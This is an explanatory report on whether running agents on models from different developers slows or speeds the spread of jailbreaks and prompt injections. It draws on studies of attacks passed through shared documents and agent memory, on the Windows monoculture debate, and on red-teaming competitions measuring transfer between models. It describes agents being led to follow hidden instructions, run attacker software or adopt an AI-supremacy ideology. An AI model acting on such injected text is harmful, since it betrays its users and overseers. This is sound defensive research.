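# Whether using models from different developers slows or speeds the spread of jailbreaks

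## Jailbreaks that pass between agents, and the two views of mixing models

A jailbreak is an input that makes an AI model do something its safety training should prevent. In the simplest case, a person words a request to a chatbot so that the large language model behind it (a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce more text) gives an answer it would normally refuse to give. Companies now also use these models to run agents, which are software that reads files, sends messages and carries out tasks for a user. Agents increasingly read what other agents have written, so a jailbreak that works on one can spread to the next.

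The models come from a handful of developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, and they aren't all vulnerable to the same attacks. An organisation with many agents can run them all on one developer's models or use models from several. Researchers disagree about whether mixing developers slows or speeds the spread of an attack.

### Chatbots, agents and two kinds of attack

A jailbreak usually comes from the user, while a prompt injection comes from someone else, who hides instructions in material an agent reads, such as a web page, an email or a report. The agent then follows those instructions as if its user had given them. This works because the user's request and the contents of the report both reach the model as text, and the software around the model can't reliably keep them apart. If the hidden instructions call for something the model should refuse, the injection is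 also a jailbreak. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), a study of attacks that spread through shared documents, included both kinds, with goals ranging from planting a note about a user's preferred soft drink to making an assistant repeatedly run the attacker's software. Attacks that spread from agent to agent nearly always arrive as injections, because the attacker isn't the second agent's user.

Unlike a chatbot, an agent works in a loop. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes the loop as planning a step, acting with the available tools, observing the outcome and starting again. Where a chatbot would answer and wait, an agent may open dozens of files that its user has never read, and may send an email or alter a document, before it reports back.

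The loop also seems to weaken the safety training. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) reports a test of OpenAI's GPT-4o in which harmful requests succeeded 12% of the time in a chat window. When the same model controlled a web browser, plain harmful requests succeeded 74% of the time, and a combination of attacks succeeded every time. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and newer models may well do better, but the gap is a reason not to judge an agent's resistance by a chat test.

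### How one agent's output becomes another's input

Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues (2025), in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, define a multi-agent system to include agents that never exchange messages but change an environment that others also use. Besides sending direct messages, agents can pass text through shared files, as when one agent writes a document and another opens it. People also carry text between agents. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) lists these human relays among its channels, giving the example of a lawyer's brief that a model drafts and other agents later read in a court filing.

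A language model retains nothing from one session to the next, so agent software typically gives it a memory by saving notes to a file and loading them when the next session starts. Text that gets into the notes can then affect an unrelated piece of writing weeks later.

Suppose forty people work on a joint project, each with a personal assistant. Developers A, B, C and D each supply the model for ten of the assistants. Alice asks her assistant, which runs on A's model, to summarise a supplier's report, and the following week asks it to draft a handover document. Bob's assistant, on B's model, reads the handover. The two assistants have no direct link and neither can open the other's memory. But if the supplier's report contained hidden instructions, and Alice's assistant saved them in its notes and then copied them into the handover, Bob's assistant reads them too. The set-up is close to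 the one in *Share-Borne AI Virus*, except that the models here come from four developers.

A hop is one passage of an attack from a compromised agent to a clean one. (*Share-Borne AI Virus* starts counting a step earlier, so its hop 1 is the original poisoned document infecting its first reader.) For an attack to hop from Alice's assistant to Bob's, Alice's assistant has to reproduce it in what it writes, and the attack has to work on Bob's model even if someone developed it against Alice's. An attack transfers when it is found on one model and also works on another.

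A first breach occurs when an attack compromises at least one agent in a population, and reach is the share of the population it eventually compromises. First breaches can be common even when average reach is much lower. Across 36 simulated workplaces and households, each with 3 to 12 assistants, *Share-Borne AI Virus* reports that a single poisoned document compromised at least one assistant in 80% of runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and in every run with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Average reach was 38% for Luna and 98% for DeepSeek. Kimi-K2.6, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, had a first breach in 78% of runs, about the same as Luna, but an average reach of 47%. All the assistants in each run used the same model, so the experiment measured four monocultures (populations in which all or most members run one model) and no mixtures.

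### The firebreak view

On the firebreak view, an attack spreading through a mixed population stops when it reaches agents whose models resist it, as a forest fire stops at a strip of cleared land. Software security researchers made a similar argument earlier, when they worried that too many computers ran the same operating system.

The view that mixing models slows jailbreaks starts from the danger of having every agent share one model. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, call this danger "monoculture collapse", in which one adversarial prompt can trigger every agent on the shared model at once. They give the example of a bank with five fraud-detection agents, all adapted from one base model, and a scheme that exploits a phrase the base model misreads. All five agents miss the scheme and, worse, their agreement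 looks like confirmation. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, make the same point about the whole economy, where only a few companies can afford to train leading models and a great many agents inherit those models' flaws.

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) models a fleet of 256 agents and calculates how much money a firm would need to hold per agent against rare, large losses. The figure is $153 if the agents fail independently, but $782, about five times as much, if they share one base model, because their losses coincide. The $153 figure is an ideal, since a firm that buys from four or five developers gets at most four or five separate sources of failure, not 256.

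Experiments also provide evidence that models differ in what they let through. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) set six coding agents to work on a shared project and gave one of them instructions to spread an ideology by direct message. They counted another agent as infected only if its memory file ended up clearly advocating the ideology. An ideology calling for AI supremacy over humans took hold in DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but failed on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4. If B's model behaved like one of the resistant models, the chain through Bob would end when his assistant read Alice's handover. Papadopoulos and colleagues describe such attacks as "brittle across models and configurations". This is about the most direct support there is for a firebreak, but the harmless ideologies they tried, such as devotion to whales, spread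 far more evenly across models. The resistant models seem to have been refusing harmful content, so they might not stop an attack that seems innocent.

The case for mixing models is even stronger when agents make decisions together. *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design* (2026) studies systems in which several agents, some of them malicious, work on the same subtask and a rule combines their answers. The results suggest that drawing the agents from a larger pool of models makes the system harder to subvert, at least for an attacker who knows the combining rule but can't see the honest agents' answers. With a mixture, the attacker has to succeed against several models, instead of finding one attack that works on every agent.

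### The weakest-model view

On the weakest-model view, the attacker needs only one success, and each developer added to a population is another chance that some model is vulnerable. After that first success, the attack reaches Bob's assistant as a handover from a colleague, which the assistant may treat with less caution than it would have given the supplier's report.

Wang and Mannby (2026), in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, tested something close to this in two commercial coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Both let a strong lead model delegate reading to a cheaper one. Wang and Mannby planted forged records in a folder of genuine files, then asked questions whose correct answers were still in the folder. When Claude Code's lead model, Opus 5, read the folder itself, it returned the forged answer in 1 of 180 trials. The count rose to 75 when it delegated the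 reading to the cheaper Haiku 4.5, but was 0 when it delegated to another copy of Opus 5, so delegation by itself did no harm. In Codex, delegating to the cheaper model raised the count from 0 to 44 on a different forgery.

They attribute the Claude Code result partly to a clue lost in the summaries. When Opus 5 read the records itself, it noticed in all 180 trials that the forgery lacked the reference line every genuine record carried. Haiku's summaries passed that clue on in only 96 of 180 trials. Of those 96, 21 still ended in the forged answer, so Opus 5 was also less careful with a summary than with the record itself. Bob's assistant is in a similar position, since it reads only what Alice's assistant wrote about the report.

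The title overstates the finding slightly. Haiku working alone gave the forged answer in 136 of 180 trials, against 75 for the combined system, so the combined system fell between its two members. The two models in each product also came from the same developer, so the experiment varied model strength but did not mix developers. In addition, a forged record gives an agent false information, whereas a prompt injection gives it instructions. When Wang and Mannby planted explicit instructions to the reading agent, the models resisted them throughout. The relay mechanism carries over to jailbreaks, but the success rates have yet to be measured.

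One of their side results suggests that the weakest model can vary with the attack. A forged official correction fooled Codex's lead model in 172 of 180 trials and Claude Code's in 31, but both models resisted a forged archivist's note.

Hammond and colleagues warn about uniformity, but they also describe an experiment by Jones and colleagues that counts against mixing models. An attacker tried to get deliberately vulnerable computer code from two models. Alone, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and a jailbroken Llama 2 70B, an older and weaker model from Meta, each produced it no more than 3% of the time. Together they produced it 43% of the time, because the attacker sent the difficult but innocent-looking parts to Claude and the objectionable parts to Llama. No agent infected another, and the models are old, but an attacker with access to only one of them could not have divided the work this way.

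### What each view counts

Much of the disagreement arises because the two sides measure different things. Suppose an attacker tries every model in a population once and jailbreaks each with probability 0.1. When a model is jailbroken, all the agents running on it are compromised together. We can then compare a population that runs on one shared model with a population split equally among five models that fail independently.

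With the shared model, there is a 10% chance that everything falls and a 90% chance that nothing does. With five models, the chance that all of them hold is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so there is a 41% chance that at least one falls. The chance that all five fall is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000.

| Outcome | One shared model | Five independent models |
|---|---|---|
| At least one agent falls (first breach) | 10% | 41% |
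| More than half the agents fall | 10% | 0.9% |
| Every agent falls | 10% | 0.001% |
| Expected share of agents that fall | 10% | 10% |

The last row is the same in both columns because each of the five models runs a fifth of the agents and is compromised a tenth of the time, so the average loss is still a tenth of the population. Mixing models replaces a rare total loss with frequent partial ones, without changing the average. For the forty assistants and four developers, the chance of at least one breach is 34% and the chance of losing all forty is one in 10,000.

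The mixture quadruples the risk of a first breach but nearly eliminates the risk of total failure, so writers who worry about different risks can draw opposite conclusions from the same correct figures. Which row matters depends on what the agents do. If any one of the forty assistants can access the project's bank account, a single breach is the disaster and the top row is the relevant one. If the agents settle questions by majority vote, the attacker needs to breach more than half of them, and the mixture cuts the chance of that by a factor of more than ten.

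The calculation assumes that the five models fail independently, which may not hold in real populations. Reid and colleagues, in the same 2025 report that warns of monoculture, point out that different base models often share training data, basic design and training methods. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) recommends diversity among agents but notes that jailbreaks transfer between models, and *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* concludes that diversity across vendors "helps less than it appears to". In the extreme case, whatever breaks one model breaks them all, and the right-hand column matches the left. Mixing models would then bring neither the extra breaches that one view predicts nor the protection that the other predicts.

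The calculation also assumes that compromised agents don't compromise others. Suppose instead that every compromised assistant compromised any agent that read its documents, whatever model the reader ran on, and that the documents eventually reached all of them. The 41% chance that at least one agent is compromised would become a 41% chance that all of them are, compared with 10% for the shared model. Mixing models would then make a total compromise more likely, contrary to the firebreak view. If attacks could spread only between agents on the same model, the figures in the table would not change. Real populations presumably fall somewhere between these cases, and how far a breach spreads in them depends on how many others each compromised agent compromises (the reproduction number, in epidemiology).

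Finally, all five models are equally weak, and the attacker tries each of them only once. The weakest-model view is mostly about attackers who look for the weakest model in the population and keep attacking it until they succeed.

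## What the software monoculture debate established

The earlier debate in software security, in the 2000s, was about Microsoft Windows, which ran on nearly every computer. Enough time has passed to check its claims against events. Worms (programs that copy themselves from one computer to another) tested some of them within months, and other researchers later counted how many security flaws different operating systems share.

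### The case against a single operating system

The debate began in September 2003 with *CyberInsecurity*, a report by seven security specialists (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003). *CyberInsecurity* argued that Microsoft's dominance was itself a security risk, and cited a survey that put Windows' market share above 97%. Its publisher, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, was a trade group that had been warning about Microsoft since the antitrust case of the 1990s.

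An attack can threaten a whole society in two ways, they reasoned. It can hit something unique and indispensable, such as air traffic control, but a country can identify such systems and pay to guard them. Or it can cascade, with each compromised computer attacking others. The worms Nimda and Slammer cascaded through Windows machines because an attack that worked on one would probably work on the next. Spare computers are no defence if they have the same flaw. The remaining defence is to run more than one kind of system, as farmers plant more than one crop so that a single blight can't destroy the whole harvest.

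Geer extended the comparison with disease in a magazine debate, Geer and Aucsmith's *Monoculture* (2003). He wrote that an attack turns a computer from victim into attacker, much as an infected person becomes infectious, and that it spreads most easily when all the machines are alike. This report calls each such spread from one agent to another a hop.

Geer and colleagues proposed a rule that no operating system should run more than 50% of the machines in a critical industry or in government. Under that rule, one flaw could still compromise half the machines, and the rule ignores how the machines are connected.

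They also argued separately that Microsoft's software was unusually bad. They estimated that its operating systems contained four to six times as much code as competitors' systems. Without counting flaws, they used the rule of thumb that complexity grows with the square of code size to conclude that Windows should have 15 to 35 times as many. If that was right, moving to another system would have helped even if everyone had moved to the same one. The same distinction applies to AI models, since replacing a weak model with a strong one is a different measure from mixing models.

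### Cost, patches and the number of systems

Dave Aucsmith, who answered Geer in the same magazine, objected mainly to the cost of using varied systems. Companies standardise because one kind of hardware and software is cheaper to buy, run and maintain, and a company that writes its own applications would have to rewrite them for each system. Airlines don't buy as many types of aircraft as they can in case a design fault grounds one. He added that computers already differed in their defences, such as firewalls and antivirus software.

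Scott Charney, Microsoft's chief security strategist, also used an airline as an example when he debated Geer at the 2004 conference of USENIX, a computing association. Krazit (2004), in *Usenix*, reported that he chose Southwest, which flew only Boeing 737s. Any of its pilots could fly any of its planes, and in exchange Southwest accepted that one order from the regulator could ground them all. Charney also argued that a company with one supplier can install patches (the supplier's fixes for flaws) more easily and pays for less training. Geer replied that some people will always fail to patch and that their infected machines then attack everyone else, but that a company on a different system would be safe from those attacks.

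Charney considered the cost to a company of buying a second system, while Geer considered the benefit to the rest of the internet when that company doesn't pass on a worm. *Risks of Monoculture*, in Communications of the ACM, calls this a tragedy of the commons, in which everyone would gain from more diversity but each buyer does better by choosing what the others have.

Bruce Schneier, one of the seven who wrote the 2003 report, came to think that it had underrated the drawbacks of diversity. In 2010 he discussed the subject with Marcus Ranum, a security expert who had rejected the report from the start. Schneier's contribution, *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*, argued that one operating system locked down by experts is far more secure than two run by people who know each less well. This is a better objection than Aucsmith's because it concerns security and not only money. It assumes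 that adding a second system leaves less expertise for the first, which a large organisation might avoid by hiring.

Schneier also thought the comparison with crops too simple. He cited the Storm worm, which infected between 1 and 10 million of more than a billion possible victims. Computers with the same operating system still differ in their firewalls, antivirus software, settings and patches, a point he credited to Ranum. According to a summary by Securosis, a security research firm, Ranum's own reasons included the different speeds at which companies patch, the loose connections between some systems, and the weakness of analogies with organisms. The same seems to hold for agents, since the attacks in *Share-Borne AI Virus* reached well under half of the identical GPT-5.6 Luna assistants on average.

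Charney argued that forced diversity doesn't solve the problem. According to audience notes by cdevers (2004), *Is an Operating System Monoculture a Threat to Security?*, he said that an attacker could write one worm that hits both Windows and Linux, or release two worms at once. He thought it would take millions of different platforms to make a real difference. As evidence, he cited the Slammer worm, which infected a tiny fraction of 1% of the machines on the internet, yet its traffic measurably slowed the whole network (Fisher, 2004, *Security Experts Debate Danger of Computing Monoculture*).

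That argument is correct about congestion. An engineer from Google told the same meeting that attacks from Windows machines had swamped the company's Unix servers, which the worm couldn't infect. Bob's assistant could be affected in a similar way if it ignored the hidden instructions in Alice's handover but trusted a figure that her compromised assistant had altered. Slammer's traffic, however, provides little evidence about whether a second operating system would have reduced the number of infected machines, which was Geer's main concern.

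Schneier agreed that "two is little better than one". He added that a network is about as secure as its least secure component, so a mixed network is open to attacks on any of its parts, which is the weakest-model view applied to computers. By the same arithmetic as for the five models, though, if two independent systems are each breached 10% of the time, at least one is breached 19% of the time but both only 1% of the time. A second system therefore makes a total loss much less likely, unless the attacker can keep trying or combine both attacks, as Charney supposed. A reader who replied to Securosis argued that the answer depends on the attacker's motive. In this view, a mixture gives a data thief more places to find a flaw, but the risks of monoculture return if the attacker wants to destroy a country's infrastructure.

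### What the worms and the flaw counts showed

Both sides argued mostly from analogy, and neither knew how many flaws different operating systems shared. In *Analysis of OS Diversity for Intrusion Tolerance*, Garcia, Bessani and colleagues (2013) compared 11 server operating systems from four families (Windows, Linux, Solaris and BSD). They started with the flaws that the US National Vulnerability Database had recorded for these systems between 1994 and 2011, and kept 2,270 after discarding unclear entries. For each of the 55 possible pairs of systems, they counted the flaws that affected both.

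Most pairs of operating systems shared few vulnerabilities. Eleven pairs shared none, and this rose to 21 when Garcia and colleagues counted only remotely exploitable flaws in servers without bundled applications. The remaining shared flaws were mostly between systems of the same family. Windows 2003 had evidently inherited many from Windows 2000, so running both would have given an organisation little extra protection.

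These counts probably overstate the danger in one respect, because a flaw listed for two systems may need a separate attack for each. They may understate it in another, because they cover only operating systems and the software that comes with them, and machines with different operating systems may run the same application. Garcia and colleagues cite an earlier count of 2,356 security notes on all kinds of products, in which 21% of the flaws affected more than one vendor.

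Diversity also slows an attacker. Suppose a service runs on several servers and works correctly as long as fewer than half of them fail. If the servers are identical, the attacker can find one unknown flaw and use it on each in turn. If they share no flaws, the attacker has to find a new one for every server needed, and someone may patch the first before the attacker finds the last.

The Witty worm, which appeared in March 2004, is a test case for whether software with few users is safer from worms. Shannon and Moore (2004), in *The Spread of the Witty Worm*, reconstructed the outbreak from traffic to a large block of almost unused internet addresses, which received about one in every 256 packets that the worm sent at random. Witty exploited a flaw in firewall products from one fairly small company, Internet Security Systems, so all its victims had taken steps to protect themselves. It began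 to spread the day after the flaw became public. Within ten seconds it had infected 110 machines, far too many for a worm starting from one computer, so the attacker must have prepared a list of targets or held compromised machines in reserve. Infections peaked in about 45 minutes.

Witty infected at most 12,000 computers, compared with 75,000 to 100,000 for Slammer. With 12,000 vulnerable machines among the internet's 4.3 billion addresses, a random packet had about a 1 in 360,000 chance of reaching one. But each infected machine sent an average of 357 packets a second, enough to reach a new victim roughly every 17 minutes. A worm can therefore spread even when very few machines are vulnerable, if it sends packets fast enough.

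Shannon and Moore concluded that users of unpopular software can no longer consider themselves safe, and this was true for the users of the 12,000 machines that Witty infected. But Witty stopped there because no other machines had the flaw. The smaller vulnerable population kept infections to between an eighth and a sixth of Slammer's but delayed the peak by only half an hour, and both worms spread much too fast for anyone to intervene. On this evidence, Geer was right that using different software limits how many machines are infected, but it gives defenders very little extra time.

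Nimda, a worm from September 2001, bundled several attacks, as Charney said an attacker could, so closing one route of infection left the others open. CERT/CC, the computer emergency centre at Carnegie Mellon University, listed five ways it spread: email, shared network folders, visits to compromised websites, a flaw in Microsoft's web server, and back doors left by earlier worms. On an infected machine, Nimda collected email addresses and mailed itself to them every ten days, according to a later note from CERT/CC (2001), while also searching for web servers to attack.

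However, all the systems on CERT/CC's list ran Windows. Nimda had several ways to infect one family of software, but it wasn't the two-platform worm that Charney imagined. It supports the more modest claim that attackers will combine methods when one isn't enough, but it isn't evidence that a second platform would have failed to stop the worm.

### Programs that fail together

Engineers had already tried diversity as a protection against ordinary mistakes. In N-version programming, several teams write a program to the same specification, all the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority answer. The method works best if the versions fail independently. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this in 1986. They had 27 students at two universities, who did not communicate with one another, each write a program that uses radar data to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor.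 Each program had to pass 200 test cases before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million random inputs. The programs failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

The usual explanation is that some inputs are hard for everyone. Suppose that 10% of inputs are hard, and that each of two programs fails on half of the hard ones and never on the rest. Each program then fails on 5% of inputs overall. If the failures were independent, both would fail together on 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, of inputs. In fact they fail together on 0.10 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 2.5%, which is ten times as often, although neither team copied from the other. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, sets out the general formula, which derives from work by Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee. If *a* and *b* are the chances that each program fails on a given input, then

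P(both fail) = E[*a*] × E[*b*] + Cov(*a*, *b*)

where E is the average over all inputs and Cov, the covariance, is positive when the inputs that are hard for one program tend to be hard for the other. The calculation for five models in the previous section set this last term to zero.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. They used the original specification, five agent products (Cursor, Claude Code, Codex, Gemini and OpenCode), 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 programs they asked for, 48 passed the 200 initial tests. On the million random inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, 3.7 times the roughly 115 expected if the programs had failed independently.

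Using different agent products reduced identical failures only a little. When two programs from the same product both had failures, they failed on exactly the same inputs in 34 of 52 pairs (65%). For programs from different products, the figure was 87 of 158 (55%). The main cause was one geometrical mistake. The specification calls for the smallest circle that contains three points, but many programs computed the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger.

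Ron and colleagues then formed every possible group of three programs, 17,296 in all, and let each group decide by majority vote.

| Failures in a million inputs | Single programs | Groups of three, voting |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 387 | 131 |
| Programs or groups with no failures | 56% | 68% |
| 95th percentile | 429 | 419 |
| Worst case | 10,469 | 419 |

They regard this as strong evidence that the method is useful even when failures are correlated. The mean makes the method look somewhat better than it is, because one bad program accounts for more than half of individual failures. Without that program, the mean for single programs would be about 173. Voting is very good at removing one bad member, but it did almost nothing about the shared mistake, which seems to be why the 95th percentile hardly moves and the worst group still fails 419 times. The experiment also used only one specification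 and one program for each combination of product, model and language.

Security questions are harder in another way, because attackers don't choose their inputs at random. Knight and Leveson, like Ron and colleagues, drew inputs at random, and joint failures were rare, at 429 in a million. But anyone who knew about the mistake with the circles could produce inputs that defeat many of the programs whenever they liked, so a low rate of joint failure on random tests offers less protection against someone looking for those failures.

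### Where the comparison with language models holds

Some of these findings apply to AI models with little change. Garcia and colleagues found the most shared flaws within families, so two models adapted from the same base would probably add less protection than two with separate origins. Agents may also share the software around the model even when the models differ. Ghanem lists shared agent software, instructions and tools among the things that can make two AI systems fail together, along with the shared training data that Reid and colleagues pointed to. The coding agents showed that having different suppliers doesn't guarantee that products fail independently.

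Geer worried about owners who never updated their machines, but a developer that runs a model on its own servers can update it for every customer at once. This removes much of the worry and slightly favours using a single model. The worry remains for models that people download and run themselves, since old copies stay unchanged. Jailbreaks are also harder to patch than the faulty routine behind a worm, because they exploit the way a model responds to text in general. More training may make the response rarer without ruling it out.

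Agents also make far fewer contacts than infected computers did. The Witty worm could send hundreds of thousands of packets for each computer it infected, while Alice's assistant might write one handover document a week for three or four readers. If half of those readers run on models that resist the attack, each document gives it only one or two chances to spread. Resistant models could therefore slow an attack among agents much more than different software slowed a worm, at least where each document has few readers.

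Language is the largest difference between conventional software and AI models, and it weakens the protection that diversity offers. *Risks of Monoculture* distinguishes attacks on an implementation, meaning one company's code, from attacks on a protocol, the common rules by which computers communicate. Diversity helps against the first kind but not the second, because machines must follow the common rules to communicate at all. Schneier made a similar point about standards such as TCP/IP, HTML and PDF. Agents from different developers communicate in ordinary language, and their models receive instructions in the same form. The Witty worm could infect only machines running the faulty firewall software, but a jailbreak written for one developer's model is text that another developer's model can also read.

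B's model may still refuse it, as the resistant models did in the experiment by Papadopoulos and colleagues. But the refusal comes from training and can fail some of the time, whereas a machine without the faulty software was immune to Witty. A database can list whether a flaw affects two operating systems, but for two models it would have to list a success rate, which may be anywhere from 0 to 100% and differ between attacks.

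Finally, a compromised agent can write a new message for each recipient. The Witty worm sent everyone the same 637 bytes, with random padding. Virus writers were already working on programs that rewrite their own code with each copy, according to *Risks of Monoculture*, but those rewrites kept the same function and served to avoid detection. An agent can fit a message to its reader, mention their shared project and phrase a request the way colleagues normally do. Charney's attacker had to build a second attack for the second platform in advance, whereas a compromised assistant might produce one in its ordinary work of writing to Bob.

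The same ability makes copying less reliable, because an assistant that summarises a document leaves things out, whereas a worm copies itself exactly. Lost detail helped the attacker in Wang and Mannby's experiment, but a summary could also omit the hidden instructions. The attack would then end with Alice's assistant, whatever model Bob's assistant uses.

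## Measuring how often a jailbreak transfers between developers' models

Garcia and colleagues could count the flaws that two operating systems shared by reading a database, but finding out how many jailbreaks work on two AI models requires running the attacks on both. Researchers record the results in a transfer matrix, a table of how often attacks found on each model succeed on each of the others. Low transfer rates between developers would support the firebreak view. If the rates were as high between developers as within one, running Bob's assistant on a different developer's model from Alice's would make it no safer.

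### Building a transfer matrix

The tester lists the models in the population, with their exact versions and settings, and uses each in turn as the source of attacks and the others as targets. For each source, the tester collects attacks that succeeded on it, then runs them unchanged on every target and once more on the source. A person, another model or a simple program judges whether each run succeeded. The tester reports transfer in each direction separately, because attacks found on developer A's model may work on developer B's far more often than the reverse.

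The transfer rate from A to B is a conditional probability, the chance that an attack works on B given that it worked on A:

T(A→B) = P(works on B | worked on A) ≈ (attacks that worked on both) / (attacks that worked on A)

Suppose A's model is the hardest to attack and C's the easiest, and testers collect 40 attacks that succeeded on A's model, 100 on B's and 200 on C's. These numbers are invented, but real tests have found a similar pattern.

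| Attacks found on | Work on A | Work on B | Work on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (40 attacks) | 24 (60%) | 22 (55%) | 28 (70%) |
| B (100 attacks) | 8 (8%) | 60 (60%) | 50 (50%) |
| C (200 attacks) | 2 (1%) | 40 (20%) | 120 (60%) |

Every attack worked once on the model it was found on, but only 60% worked there a second time, because a model's answers vary from run to run. The fair baseline for transfer rates is therefore 60%. Attacks found on A work on B 55% of the time, almost as often as B's own attacks do, so changing developers hardly affects them. Attacks found on B work on A 8% of the time.

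A single average would hide this difference. If the testers pool the 300 attacks found on B and C, 10 of them work on A, or about 3%. If they had collected 200 from B and 100 from C instead, 17 would have worked on A, or nearly 6%, even though the models were the same.

Published figures also use other definitions. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues, 2026) calls a prompt transferable if it produces harmful behaviour on both the source and the target model. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026; short for "systematisation of knowledge", a survey with its own experiments) reports the share of all prompts crafted on the source that succeed on the target, including prompts that failed on the source. Suppose the 40 successful attacks on A came from 400 attempts, and that 38 of the 360 failures would have worked on B. The share of attempts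 that work on both models is then 22 in 400, or 5.5%. The *SoK* rate is 60 in 400, or 15%. The conditional rate is still 22 in 40, or 55%. All three rates are correct, but figures from different papers are comparable only if they use the same definition.

### What the public competitions found

The largest matrices come from two public competitions run by Gray Swan AI, a security company, with support from the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers. Participants won money for making anonymised agents break their rules. The organisers then reran a selection of the successful attacks on all the models.

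*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a competition held in March and April 2025, in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models and succeeded more than 62,000 times. The organisers then tried 4,700 selected successful attacks on 19 models. Attacks found on resistant models tended to work on less resistant ones. Models from the same developer, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, or GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, also had similar weaknesses. This gives some support for using models from different developers, but models from the same developer aren't always equally resistant. Attacks found on OpenAI's o3 were among the most transferable, while OpenAI's o3-mini was among the models most vulnerable to attacks found on other models.

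The second competition is closer to the case of Alice and Bob, since all its attacks were prompt injections. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The organisers reran 2,679 successful attacks on those 13 models and two others. On average the attacks worked 53% of the time on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL 235B, 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5% on Opus 4.5, but the rates varied considerably with the model they had first succeeded against.

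| Attacks found on | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | at least 50% (rerun) | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | over 10% | up to 69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5, Grok 4 | 1–5% | over 10% on each |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on the more vulnerable models |

The Qwen results support the view that using models from different developers slows the spread of jailbreaks. If Alice's assistant ran on Qwen3 VL and Bob's on Opus 4.5, an attack developed against Alice's model would have failed on Bob's every time in this test. The Opus results point the other way, because attacks that broke Opus, the most resistant model, worked on every other model about half the time or more. Mixing in other developers' models would have offered little protection against someone with such an attack.

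Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks strong enough to overcome thorough safety training exploit something more general in how models follow instructions. Part of the difference may also come from who wrote the attacks. A few skilled participants produced a disproportionate share of the successful attacks, and they were presumably the most likely to break Opus 4.5. Their attacks might have transferred well even if found on a weaker model.

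The Opus group had only 44 attacks, so its measured rate of 44% is compatible with a true rate of roughly 30% to 60%. The competition's rules probably inflated the transfer rate. Participants could see what worked on one model and adapt it for the next, so an attack listed under one source model may be based on one that worked on another. They could also see the agent's whole conversation beforehand, which real attackers rarely can.

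The rates also depend on the model version. Of the attacks, 16% succeeded against Gemini 3 Pro, which the organisers added for the reruns, compared with 45% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. A firm that upgraded from 2.5 Pro to 3 Pro would have cut its exposure to these attacks by almost two thirds without adding another developer's model.

### Rates by kind of attack

The competitions pooled whatever attacks participants came up with, whereas Xu and colleagues ran 13 published attack methods on 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, and measured transfer for each method. Their four source models were DeepSeek-v3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. The targets were Google's Gemma-3-27B, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B. The table groups their results by type of attack.

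| Kind of attack | Methods tested | Average success on the target |
|---|---|---|
| Automated search guided by a model's internal scores | 1 | 43% |
| Conversation over several turns | 1 | 31% |
| Prompts that another language model writes and refines | 2 | 28–30% |
| Framing and persuasion designed by people | 4 | 11–36% |
| Scrambled or altered text | 2 | 4–23% |
| Gaps in safety training, such as less common languages | 2 | 4–19% |
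| Variations on a stock template | 1 | 8% |

Transfer rates can vary as much within one kind of attack as between kinds, so the kind of attack is only a rough guide to how often a jailbreak transfers. The best and worst methods differ by a factor of more than ten, so a transfer matrix built from one method could support either the view that using models from different developers slows the spread of jailbreaks or the view that it speeds the spread.

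These rates include prompts that failed on the source model, so they don't measure how often a successful jailbreak transfers. Xu and colleagues also report a transfer ratio, which is the success rate on the target divided by the success rate on the source. For each pair of models, this ratio is an upper limit on the share of successful jailbreaks that transfer, because the prompts that worked on both models can't outnumber those that worked on the target. The ratio averaged 0.46 for the automated search and 0.14 for one of the methods that exploit training gaps, so on average at most 46% and 14% of the prompts that worked on the source also worked on the target.

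The average ratio was above 1 for three methods, reaching 2.62 for one, which would mean that the attacks worked better on the targets than on the sources. Xu and colleagues explain that a prompt crafted against a strong model may fail there and still defeat a weaker one. That is plausible, but averaging the ratios exaggerates the effect. The method with the ratio of 2.62 succeeded on only 2.5% of requests against Claude 3.7, one of the sources, and dividing by so small a number gives a very large ratio. Its average success was about 26% on the four sources and 11% on the targets, so it worked better on the sources overall.

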